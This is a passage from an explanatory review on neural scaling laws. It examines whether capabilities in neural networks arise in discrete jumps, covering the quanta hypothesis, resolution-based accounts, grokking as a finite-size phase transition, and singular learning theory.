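Even clusters that last indefinitely would show only effective discreteness, since successful runs pass through intermediate states. An abrupt change also need not split the runs into separate groups. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks from 50 seeds at each of several amounts of data close to the point where networks begin to grok modular addition. They measured how strongly the variation in each network's internal representations was concentrated in a few directions. This concentration increases as the network generalises. At the two largest problem sizes, where the change was sharpest, its distribution across seeds had one peak rather than two.

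## How many small jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow, even if single abilities arrive abruptly. Over a wide range, the loss follows a *power law*, in which each doubling of size removes the same fraction of the loss above some floor. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that this smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps.

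### A power law from a list of skills

The hypothesis has three parts. First, what a model must learn divides into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called *quanta*, each of which a model either has or lacks. Second, some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and a well-trained model acquires the most useful ones first, so its performance depends only on how many it has acquired. Third, the frequencies at which the quanta are needed for predictions follow a power law, much as word frequencies do.

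To derive the loss, number the quanta from the most used to the least, and let a fraction pₖ of all predictions need the k-th:

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / Z.

Here α is a positive constant, and Z makes the fractions add up to 1. Assume that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

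L(n) = a + (b − a) · (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ L∞ + C · n^(−α),

where C is a constant and L∞ = a is the loss of a model with every quantum. The last step works because the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k beyond n is close to n^(−α)/α.

For example, let α be 1, a be 0 and b be 1, and suppose a model must see 100 examples of a quantum to learn it:

| Quanta learned | Loss | Further fall from the next quantum | Training examples needed |
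|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.005 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.0000006 | 160 million |

Michaud and colleagues derive a law for model size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A model with N parameters then learns a number of quanta proportional to N, and the loss above L∞ falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that learning a quantum takes a minimum number of examples, τ. In a dataset of D examples, the n-th quantum appears D·pₙ times. The last quantum learned is the one for which this equals τ, so n is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss above L∞ falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

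With α = 1, the exponents are 1 for parameters and ½ for data, so using 100 times as many parameters would divide the loss by 100, while using 100 times as much data would divide it by only 10. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

Real exponents are much smaller. The researchers measured an α of about 0.083 for model size in the Pythia models. On this theory, a model with the 1,000 most common quanta would still have 54% of its avoidable loss (the part above L∞), and a model with a million would have 30%. After n quanta, the next one removes about α/n of the remaining avoidable loss. After 1,000 quanta, that is less than 0.01%, a jump too small to see on any plot of the average loss.

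The theory assumes that all quanta help equally where they apply, but if rare quanta help more, because rare tokens are harder to guess, the loss curve gains only a slowly varying logarithmic correction. The assumption that the frequencies follow a power law matters much more, and the theory does not explain it. The theory therefore does not predict α, only how the exponents for parameters, data and frequencies relate to one another. Experiments can check those relations.

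### Five hundred parities at once

The researchers first tested the mechanism on a task made of 500 sparse parities. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 random bits. The control bit that is on selects the subtask, which determines the three random bits whose parity is the label. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask was about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. A training batch of 20,000 examples held about 6,900 from the most common subtask and about one from the rarest.

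On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped, as it does when a network learns a single parity. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency, and the mean loss fell smoothly along a power law. The same pattern held as networks got wider or datasets got larger, with networks learning a given subtask only above a certain scale. The results for width were noisier, possibly because the initial weights affected which subtasks a network learned.

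The exponents agreed less well with the theory. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45. Part of the gap arose because the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected, with learning time proportional to frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. Correcting for this alone would raise the prediction only to 0.35. The small number of subtasks probably contributed too, because the loss must approach zero as the network learns the last ones, which steepens the end of the curve.

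Mathematical work supports the mechanism in simple networks. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer network that learns to imitate another network with many neurons. It learns to match each of those neurons abruptly, but these transitions happen on such different timescales that the total error follows a smooth power law. In a real network, skills share weights and could interfere with one another. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests why they may still behave as if separate. Weights that serve frequent skills change so much faster than the rest that the network in effect learns in stages.

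This shows that jumps can add up to a smooth curve. But the researchers built both the separate units and the power law into the data, and ordinary text may contain neither.

### Single tokens in the Pythia models

For evidence about language, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from the network's internal representations. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the rest varied widely. This was not the bimodal distribution that would result if each token depended on one quantum and its loss took one value without the quantum and another with it.

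The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers borrowed two terms from genetics to explain the difference. A *monogenic* token depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene. A *polygenic* token depends on several quanta, each of which lowers the loss a little when the model learns it, so the token's loss curve can be gradual even though every quantum is all-or-nothing.

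Many tokens probably do depend on several quanta. Predicting a name can require grammar, knowledge of the subject and information about who appeared earlier in the text. But the reply is too flexible to defend the theory, because enough small steps can approximate any falling curve. Suppose a token's loss falls from 6 bits to 2 through 40 quanta worth 0.1 bits each. Measured at seven model sizes, this would look the same as continuous improvement. If sharp curves count as support for the theory and gradual curves are classed as polygenic, no token's curve can count against it.

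Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledged that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also warned that the sharp curves could be noise. Michaud later checked other random seeds and found that some of the curves were noise.

Geneticists can call a trait polygenic with confidence because they can identify genes without looking at the trait. The quanta theory requires a similarly independent way to identify quanta. If models first learn a quantum at one billion parameters, the loss should drop at that size on every token whose prediction uses it. One fixed list of quanta should also account for the loss curves of millions of tokens.

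The researchers made a first attempt at such a list. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient of each token's loss with respect to the weights. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped the tokens by this similarity. Many of the 400 groups made sense. One consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. However, this is weak evidence for discreteness, because the algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the data have natural divisions.

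The sizes of the groups provide a better test. If α is 0.083, group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The researchers measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. The same method gave about −1.1 on the parity task, where the true exponent was −1.4. An uncertainty of 0.2 would allow any α between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the avoidable loss takes about five times as many quanta at the upper end of that range and more than 30 million times as many at the lower end. Agreement within so wide a range is weak evidence for the theory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that groups found after training often do not correspond to skills that a person would recognise.

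Kangaslahti and colleagues found sudden changes beneath smooth token curves. These are closer to the evidence required to support the polygenic reply, although each change need not be a separate skill.

### Resolution instead of units

The main alternative, which Michaud also described in the 2023 interview, is that a network approximates a function and a larger network approximates it at finer resolution. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) had already turned this idea into a scaling law.

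A photograph consists of millions of numbers, but photographs of a face vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the angle and the lighting. Let d be the number of independent ways in which the data vary, as far as the task is concerned. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network divides this d-dimensional space into small regions and uses a simple approximation in each. Regions of width s number about s^(−d), so the width shrinks like N^(−1/d) as the number of parameters N grows. ReLU networks compute functions made of straight pieces. A straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and squaring the error gives s⁴. The loss above its floor therefore falls like

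N^(−4/d).

With d = 8, the exponent is 0.5. Halving the width of every region takes 256 times as many parameters and divides the loss by 16.

This view doesn't assume a list of skills or a power law in their frequencies. It would lead us to expect the loss on individual tokens to fall gradually, whereas the quanta theory has to explain such curves as polygenic, meaning that each token depends on many skills. It explains why smooth improvement lasts over many orders of magnitude, since even a small gain in resolution takes many parameters in a high-dimensional space. It also explains why different architectures have similar exponents on the same data, because the dimension d depends mostly on the data and the task.

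Regions differ from quanta because a larger network can redraw all of them instead of adding new ones to a fixed list. Sharp loss curves on individual tokens are also compatible with this view. Where the right answer alternates rapidly across the data, a network barely improves until its regions are narrower than the pattern, and then it improves quickly. A smooth rise in resolution can therefore produce a late and fairly steep drop in loss on particular inputs.

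Sharma and Kaplan independently estimated the theory's dimension d from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's last hidden layer. In networks trained to imitate a random network with 2 to 19 input features, the estimate was very close to 4 divided by the scaling exponent.

Language models fit the theory much less well. Their size exponent of about 0.076 implies a d of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90, which would give an exponent of at most 0.044. They treat 4/d as a lower bound because a network can learn a function with simple structure faster than a generic one, and because the measured dimension can exceed the true one. This defence resembles the appeal to polygenic tokens. It attributes an exponent that is too large to simple structure, so only one that is too small would contradict the theory.

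Parity is a harder case for the approximation view. Changing one relevant bit always reverses the label, so there is no smooth function to approximate. Networks solve the problem by finding the three bits that matter. Dividing the space of 100-bit strings more and more finely would require an impossible number of regions. At least for algorithmic tasks like this, it is more natural to describe what the network learns as a particular computation than as a level of resolution.

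### Why a smooth average fits both pictures

A loss curve exponent of 0.076 can come from quanta whose frequencies fall as k^(−1.076) or from data that vary in 53 dimensions. Each theory has a free parameter that can be set to match the curve, so the match isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

The average is also almost unaffected by how suddenly each skill arrives. To see this, keep the list of skills and their frequencies but let every skill develop gradually. Measure N in units of the parameters that one quantum takes up, set L∞ to 0 and b to 1, and let the loss on predictions that need skill k be f(N/k), where f falls from 1 to 0. In the original theory f is a step, equal to 1 while N is below k and to 0 afterwards. Replacing the sum over skills by an integral gives, for large N,

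Σ pₖ · f(N/k) ≈ K · N^(−α).

The shape of f affects only the constant K, as long as f itself falls faster than N^(−α).

If f(u) = exp(−u), each skill needs a 22-fold increase in model size to go from 10% to 90% complete, which is too gradual to call a jump. With α = 0.083, the average loss has the same exponent as before and is about 4% lower at every size. A researcher who fits the constant to the data could not tell the two cases apart. The power law reflects how widely the skills are spread over model sizes, and gives very little evidence about whether any of them is all-or-nothing.

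Other derivations reach the same curve without mentioning skills. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from the power law in word frequencies, by way of how vocabulary and information grow as texts get longer. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives it from two measurable properties of language. It also cites work by Barkeshli and others, who observed power-law scaling with data from random walks on graphs that had no explicit power law. If that result holds more widely, the third part of the quanta hypothesis may not be necessary.

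The exponents are hard to estimate precisely. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) re-examined four published collections of training runs with the standard fitting procedure and found, for each collection, other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute budget, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Matching a single fit is therefore weak evidence for a theory that predicts an exponent, and a mismatch should also be interpreted cautiously.

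### A prediction that fails, and skills that take turns

The quanta theory's most definite prediction is that the exponent for data should equal α/(1+α), where α is the exponent for parameters. The data exponent should therefore always be the smaller of the two. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which trained more than 400 language models, published a fit with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given 0.34 for parameters, the theory predicts 0.25 for data, fairly close to the fitted value.

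*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) then recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and repeated the fit. The new exponents were 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published values had made the fit worse. From the new parameter exponent, the theory predicts 0.26 for data, so the measured value is too high by more than four standard errors. The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, and the new fit gives a larger one. The reconstruction is incomplete, and the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei describe applies here too, but the better fit is clearly further from the theory than the original one.

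This may be because the theory treats skills as independent, although they compete for the same training steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues, including Michaud, trained a two-layer network on two parities, one ten times as frequent as the other (*Physics of Skill Learning*, 2025). If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rarer parity would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and it began to improve rapidly only once the network had learned the common one. The researchers call this the *domino effect*.

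One explanation for why a network learns a common skill before a rare one is the optimizer. In ordinary gradient descent, the gradients of the two skills add up, so the rare skill always makes a little progress. SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. While the common skill's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly every sign, and the rare skill makes no progress. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient almost vanishes, and the network learns the rare skill with full-size steps.

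In the idealised *domino model*, the network learns skills one at a time, spending equally long on each, however rare it is. The loss above the floor then falls as a power of training steps, with the same exponent α as for parameters. This is closer to the re-estimated Chinchilla values. But the model is an extreme case, because Adam's behaviour lies between that of SignGD and ordinary gradient descent. In new experiments on the 500 parities, the exponents depended on Adam's settings, and with the best settings they tended to fall between the predictions of the quanta and domino models.

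The domino model also gives a different reason why skills can look sudden, which is that they start late. Each skill improves at the same constant rate during its turn. The first has a transition share of 0.89, while the hundredth has a share of 0.008 only because it starts 99 turns later.

Liu and colleagues also studied a less idealised model, in which every skill is a direction in the space of weights. When there are more skills than dimensions, the directions overlap and the skills interfere. With 1,000 skills whose frequencies fell like 1/k, as word frequencies roughly do, this model had a size exponent of about 0.34, close to the Chinchilla value. With the same frequencies, the quanta and domino models both give an exponent of zero. The quanta hypothesis claims both that skills are separate units and that each is all-or-nothing. The first claim can be true without the second, because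 a skill's level in this model is a continuous number, so a network can learn each separate skill by degrees.

### Skills built from other skills

Quanta can also depend on one another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) names the assumption that subtasks are independent as one of the main limitations of the 2023 theory. They changed the parity task so that several control bits could be on at once. With one control bit on, the label was the parity of four bits out of 64. With all four on, it was the parity of all 16 bits that the four simple subtasks used.

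When training included the simple subtasks as well as the combined one, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined subtask within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 learned it when trained on the combined subtask alone. Learning it directly is hard because there are nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose 4. A network that has already learned the four small parities only has to combine them.

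All five subtasks appeared equally often, yet the networks learned the simple ones first. This contradicts the second part of the quanta hypothesis, which says that frequency alone determines the order of learning. The combined subtask is also a case that the polygenic reply doesn't cover, because that reply assumes the benefits of several quanta add up. Knowing three of the subtask's four parts is no better than guessing, just as knowing only some of the bits of a single parity is no better than guessing.

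Two skills that a network learns as distinct units need not occupy distinct parts of it, which bears on the definition of a quantum as an "indivisible computational module". The researchers trained networks on two separate families of subtasks, then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family's combined subtask. The networks often kept some ability to do the other family's subtask, because both depended on the same neurons. The amount of overlap varied with the random seed, and extra training that penalised unnecessary connections separated the two.

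### A joint law for size and data

The 2023 theory treats a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data separately. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a 2026 argument by Michaud that combines them. In this argument, model size and the amount of unique text together limit how many quanta a model can learn, and the loss above the floor depends on that number. The terms for size and data then share an outer exponent, whereas in the standard Chinchilla law each contributes to the loss separately.

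Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested a law of this shape, although they did not derive it from quanta:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

Here α and β are separate fitted exponents, and the standard law is the case k = 1. On two large collections of training runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the law with fitted k predicted the loss of models outside the fitted range considerably better than the standard law. On the original Chinchilla data, k was much closer to 1, and the two laws did about equally well.

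Multiplying the inner exponents by k gives the exponents for size and data alone, which one can compare with the quanta prediction. In the collection that Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the exponents are 0.23 for size and 0.20 for data, and the quanta relation predicts 0.18 for data. In the other collection they are 0.13 and 0.16, and the relation predicts 0.12 for data. The theory therefore does well on the first collection but poorly on the second, where it wrongly predicts a smaller exponent for data than for size. The shared exponent doesn't particularly support the theory either, since researchers at OpenAI used a law with one in 2020, before anyone had proposed quanta.

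### Michaud's later view

In the January 2026 essay, Michaud preferred a weak version of the hypothesis, in which only some skills are discrete. The power law can still be derived from this version, because gradual skills with the same frequencies produce the same curve. But that also means the power law is no longer evidence that any skills are discrete, so that claim needs evidence about particular skills.

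Michaud also acknowledged that discreteness has no formal definition here. A definition would have to specify what counts as a single skill, and that choice can determine whether learning looks sudden, as it did in the linear-map task.

Michaud also did not know of a clean experiment that could falsify the hypothesis. The weak version is harder to falsify, because finding a thousand gradual skills would not rule out a discrete one. A claim about one named skill in one kind of network is easier to refute. For example, the three-layer networks of Zhao and colleagues are evidence against the claim that small transformers either have the correct rule for forming questions or lack it entirely.

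## Whether any of these transitions is a true discontinuity

Discreteness may have no formal definition for skills in language models, but physicists have a formal definition of abrupt change in general, and several groups have applied it to neural networks.

### What makes a change a phase transition

In a phase transition, a system's large-scale behaviour changes abruptly while a *control parameter*, such as temperature, varies smoothly. An *order parameter*, such as density, distinguishes the two kinds of behaviour. The strict definition requires a singularity, a point where the order parameter jumps or its curve stops being smooth. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) explains why such transitions arise in very large systems. The laws that govern the parts are smooth, and a finite sum of smooth functions is also smooth,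 but an infinite sum need not be.

Suppose a system of d parts can be in state A or state B, and the probability of each state is proportional to exp(−d·S), where S is a cost per part. If B's cost is lower than A's by δ, then

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−dδ)).

This probability rises from 10% to 90% while δ changes by 4.4/d, which is 0.44 for ten parts and 0.0044 for a thousand. The curve gets steeper as the system grows, but it becomes a step only in the limit of infinite size.

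Physicists distinguish three cases:

| Kind of change | In the infinite limit | As finite systems get larger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | The order parameter jumps | The rise keeps sharpening, and two separate states compete near the threshold | Water boiling |
| Continuous transition | The order parameter has a singularity but no jump | The rise keeps sharpening, and fluctuations at the threshold keep growing | Iron losing its magnetism when heated |
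| Smooth crossover | There is no singularity | The rise stops sharpening, and fluctuations level off | Water at very high pressure changing from liquid-like to gas-like |

We can therefore test whether a capability is "fundamentally discrete" by checking whether its rise sharpens towards a jump as the system grows, as in a first-order transition. A continuous transition doesn't qualify, because the order parameter still passes through every intermediate value.

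A steep curve from a single network is compatible with all three cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes that grokking experiments usually don't include a large-size limit. It recommends using an order parameter other than the score the transition is supposed to explain, because a change in test accuracy alone may be a property of the test.

### Enlarging the number system

Bi and colleagues designed their grokking experiment to meet these requirements. They trained networks to add modulo a prime number p. They treated p as the system size and the fraction f of all p² pairs used in training as the control parameter. They kept the architecture and optimizer fixed and trained networks with 50 different seeds at each combination of p and f. A first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, with f between 15% and 80%. A follow-up covered six primes from 149 to 397, with f between 36%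 and 46%.

They measured the variance of the network's representations of unseen pairs along the five strongest directions and divided it by the variance along all the others. Their order parameter m is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the last part of training. A network that represents numbers with a few waves has a high m.

They first plotted m against f for each prime. The rise was broad for small primes and became narrower for larger ones, always near the same fraction. A crossover can also sharpen over a limited range of sizes, so they next computed a quantity that physicists use to locate transitions, the Binder cumulant:

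U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote an average over seeds. U describes the shape of the distribution of m, whatever its scale. At a true transition, systems of every size should have about the same U, so their curves should cross at one point. The curves crossed near f = 0.39 in the first sweep and near 0.418 in the follow-up, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

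The researchers then examined the variance of m between seeds, which peaks near the threshold. They fitted the height of this peak with a power law in p, which grows without limit, and with A(1 − e^(−bp)), which levels off. Each formula has two adjustable constants. The power law scored better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard measure for comparing such fits, by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the follow-up. These differences mean that the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first sweep, which had 13 data points, and about 16 times in the follow-up, which had six.

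These results favour a transition over a simple crossover, but they don't show which kind. In a first-order transition, the minimum of U should become clearly negative as the system grows. Extrapolated to infinite p, this minimum was 0.00 ± 0.16 in the first sweep, which suggests a continuous transition, and −0.67 ± 0.11 in the follow-up, which suggests a first-order one. However, a few extreme runs can also make U negative, and the seeds showed no sign of the two clusters that competing states would produce. Bi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the transition is first-order or continuous, and so whether it is a jump.

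### Limits of the size test

The levelling curve was a weak alternative to test against. It rises fastest at the start, so it would fit badly if the peak grew slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off only beyond p = 397. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and estimates of how the transition scales with size were unstable. One ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes the researchers compared.

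It's also unclear what the infinite limit would be. The network's representations always had 128 dimensions, and Bi and colleagues expect this to become a constraint if p grows much further. Growing the network along with p would be a different experiment.

The threshold may also partly reflect how fast networks learn, since some networks below it might have generalised with more training. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At f = 0.4, this allows about 18,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 but only 325 for p = 397.

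*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) reports a related threshold at a weight decay of about 0.016. Networks almost never generalised within the allotted training below this value, and the time they needed above it fell steeply, from 1,090 epochs at a weight decay of 0.1 to 83 at 2.0. Three architectures without attention had similar thresholds, between 0.014 and 0.051. Verma leaves the strict test to later work because it requires denser measurements across sizes.

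Even a clear first-order result from Bi and colleagues would show only that slightly more data changes the kind of network that training ends with, not that any network jumps during training. The experiment also covers one architecture and one small family of tasks, although subtraction and multiplication gave similar results, with thresholds of 0.465 and 0.431.

### Jumps in solvable models

Theorists can take the infinite limit analytically for some simplified networks. Rubin and colleagues did this for very wide two-layer networks with high-dimensional inputs. They assume that training adds noise at every step and continues until the weights settle into a stable distribution. This distribution is the *Bayesian posterior*, which gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was before seeing the data. The control parameter can be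 the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network, but not training time.

In one task, the target depends on a single hidden direction in the input. The order parameter measures how closely a neuron's weights align with that direction. With little data, its most probable value is zero, meaning no alignment. As the amount of data increases, full alignment becomes more probable, until it is as probable as no alignment. At that point, nearly every neuron is either fully aligned or not aligned at all.

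The network as a whole changes more gradually. Each neuron that lines up reduces the remaining error, so lining up the others helps less. Rubin and colleagues compare this to steam in a shrinking container, which condenses a few droplets at a time because each droplet relieves the pressure. In their calculation for modular addition with 401 numbers, the error falls by 30% over the stage in which only some neurons have lined up. The improvement has a sharp starting point but no jump, although each neuron is nearly all-or-nothing.

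In simulations of the hidden-direction task, improvement began more sharply in larger networks, as the theory predicted. But the theory's approximation averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test performance. The theory therefore explains how useful features appear, but not the long delay before generalisation.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses the previous-token head, which is part of the induction circuit in real language models. The paper's one-layer network must output the preceding token at each position in a sequence of random tokens. The head can attend evenly to the whole sequence, attend only to the preceding token, or do something in between.

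Copying is fundamentally discrete with ordinary softmax attention but not with linear attention. With softmax attention, spreading attention evenly and copying are two separate minima of the loss. In the main example, the copying minimum becomes the lower one at about 300 training sequences, and the best solution jumps from one to the other. With linear attention, the head starts to use the context at a continuous transition, and copying then develops through a smooth crossover.

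Networks trained with Adam agreed closely with both predictions. All the softmax networks reached the lowest minimum, but for linear attention the researchers reported only the runs that reached it. This is the best evidence so far for a true jump in a part of a known circuit, because the theory, sampling from the posterior and ordinary training all agree, though it concerns only one head on an artificial task. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax head shows no sign of the change before the threshold, but that conclusion applies across a series of networks trained on increasing amounts of data. Within one run, the attention pattern changes through small updates that a researcher could observe.

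They also observe that we cannot tell a transition from a crossover by how training time grows with sequence length, since either can have a definite timescale. This limitation applies to the proof by Muşat and colleagues that the time to form an induction circuit grows with the square of the number of pairs.

The type of transition also varies between other models. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves two simple models of grokking and derives exact critical exponents, which describe how quantities behave near the threshold. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds that ReLU neurons take on separate roles through a continuous transition as the amount of data increases.

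Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, compared a solvable model with a real language model. They trained BERT-Small, which fills in missing words, five times on each of several fixed amounts of text. Attention heads that link words by grammar appeared within a narrow range of amounts, where the loss also changed abruptly.

In the solvable model, several attention heads must find the one informative token in a sequence. In the limit where the number of training sequences and the number of dimensions grow to infinity in a fixed ratio, the test error has a singularity at a critical value of that ratio. When the signal has several components, the heads can learn them at separate thresholds, from strongest to weakest. The derivation relies on an unproven assumption, though simulations with 2,000 dimensions support it. The experiment with BERT used only one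 model size, so it doesn't show whether the rise would keep sharpening in larger models.

### Two solutions compete as data grow

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the posterior shifts between regions of weight space as the number of examples n increases. The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n + c.

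L is the lowest loss in the region and c is roughly constant. λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures complexity, and is small when the best solution has many neighbours that do nearly as well. With few examples, the posterior can concentrate in a simple region despite its higher loss. As the number of examples n grows, the term nL outgrows the others, and the posterior moves to regions that are more complex but fit better.

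Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked this out for a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane. In one solution, five of the arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores one input. In a better one, all six form a hexagon:

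| Solution | L | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The constant c is about 2.75 higher for the hexagon. The two free energies are equal when 0.02055·n = 1.5·ln n + 2.75, which gives n ≈ 601. When the researchers sampled from the posterior, the hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700 examples.

Even this switch is gradual. If the pentagon and hexagon were the only options, the hexagon's share of the posterior under the formula would rise from 10% at about 480 examples to 90% at about 720. The transition is smooth rather than singular because the network is small and the threshold lies at a finite number of examples.

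### The favoured solution may be out of reach

Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent change a pentagon into a hexagon. The posterior compares all settings of the weights, however far apart. Gradient descent moves one network in small steps, so if a region of high loss lies between two solutions, the network may stay at the worse one. And if the training set is fixed, n doesn't change, so the posterior doesn't switch between solutions during training.

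Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of transition have "no *necessary* relation", but they propose a weaker link, in which every jump between solutions during training corresponds to some switch in the posterior. Their calculations supported this for most of the jumps they observed and were inconclusive for two.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that singular learning theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but that stochastic gradient descent can be derived as an approximation to a Bayesian update. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds little reason in advance to expect gradient descent to prefer the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior, but cites growing evidence that it does.

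In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) measured how long a network can remain at the wrong solution. Their three-layer linear network had two features to learn. They chose a level of weight decay at which learning both was best, but learning only one was also a local minimum. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs from random weights, but when it started from the one-feature solution, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly.

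As the researchers lowered the learning rate, which reduces the noise in training, the escape time grew exponentially, as expected when random jolts push a particle over a barrier. But they had deliberately put the network in the trap, and the randomly initialised network never fell into it. The experiment shows that trapping can produce a delay like the one in grokking, but it doesn't show that trapping causes the delay in ordinary training.

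There may be no such barrier in ordinary grokking. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises a rival account that compares grokking to the slow settling of glass. In that account, solutions that generalise occupy much more of the weight space than those that memorise, and the number of accessible states doesn't collapse between them, but training takes a long time to reach the solutions that generalise. Bi and colleagues think a transition explains their shared crossings and growing fluctuations more easily than a general slowdown does.

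Other tests partly support the link between the posterior and training. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) finds that networks trained with Adam first plateau near the error that theory predicts for a solution without specialised neurons, then reach the better solution. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), rapid improvements coincide with rapid rises in the estimated learning coefficient. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether free energy predicts the rate of transitions, in one of several small experiments with mixed results.

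### More than an S-shaped curve

A common criticism of this literature is that "phase transition" is often just a name for an S-shaped curve. If a capability depends on several parts, such a curve needs no special explanation, because the product-of-parts model produces one from smooth equations. Bi and colleagues similarly criticize studies that declare a transition after fitting an S-shaped curve to one training run.

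*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) uses the term in this looser way. Wang trained small networks on a logical function with four inputs and no separate test set. A measure of how disturbances spread through the gradients rose from 0.90 to 1.20 during training, passing 1 at about the time the networks learned the task. Wang compared eight network sizes, but the measure changed continuously over training, and passing 1 is not a singularity.

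Murfet, a researcher on the polygon study, has replied to this kind of criticism by distinguishing two meanings of "transition". A Bayesian transition is a sudden shift of the posterior as the number of examples grows. A dynamical transition is the drop in a loss curve during training, and Murfet grants that it has no agreed formal definition. Murfet's group uses the term when training stays near one critical point of the loss, where every slope is zero, and later moves near another.

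This definition requires more than an S-shaped curve. The plateaus must also lie near critical points, which researchers can check, as Chen and colleagues did for the polygons. But it doesn't require a discontinuity, since the smooth product-of-parts model also meets it. The criticism is therefore right about training time in these cases, though it doesn't apply to the singularities that theorists have derived for increasing amounts of data.

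The amount of data and training time are most closely linked when a network sees each example only once, as language models do for most of their text, because each training step then adds new data. For this kind of training, Catteau and colleagues relate the critical amounts of data in their solvable model to the times at which heads specialise. Some abrupt changes in language models could therefore reflect a threshold in the amount of data, while others come only from the path that gradient descent takes. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train networks to convergence on fixed datasets of many sizes to see whether the threshold remains, and repeat this with increasingly large networks to see whether it sharpens.
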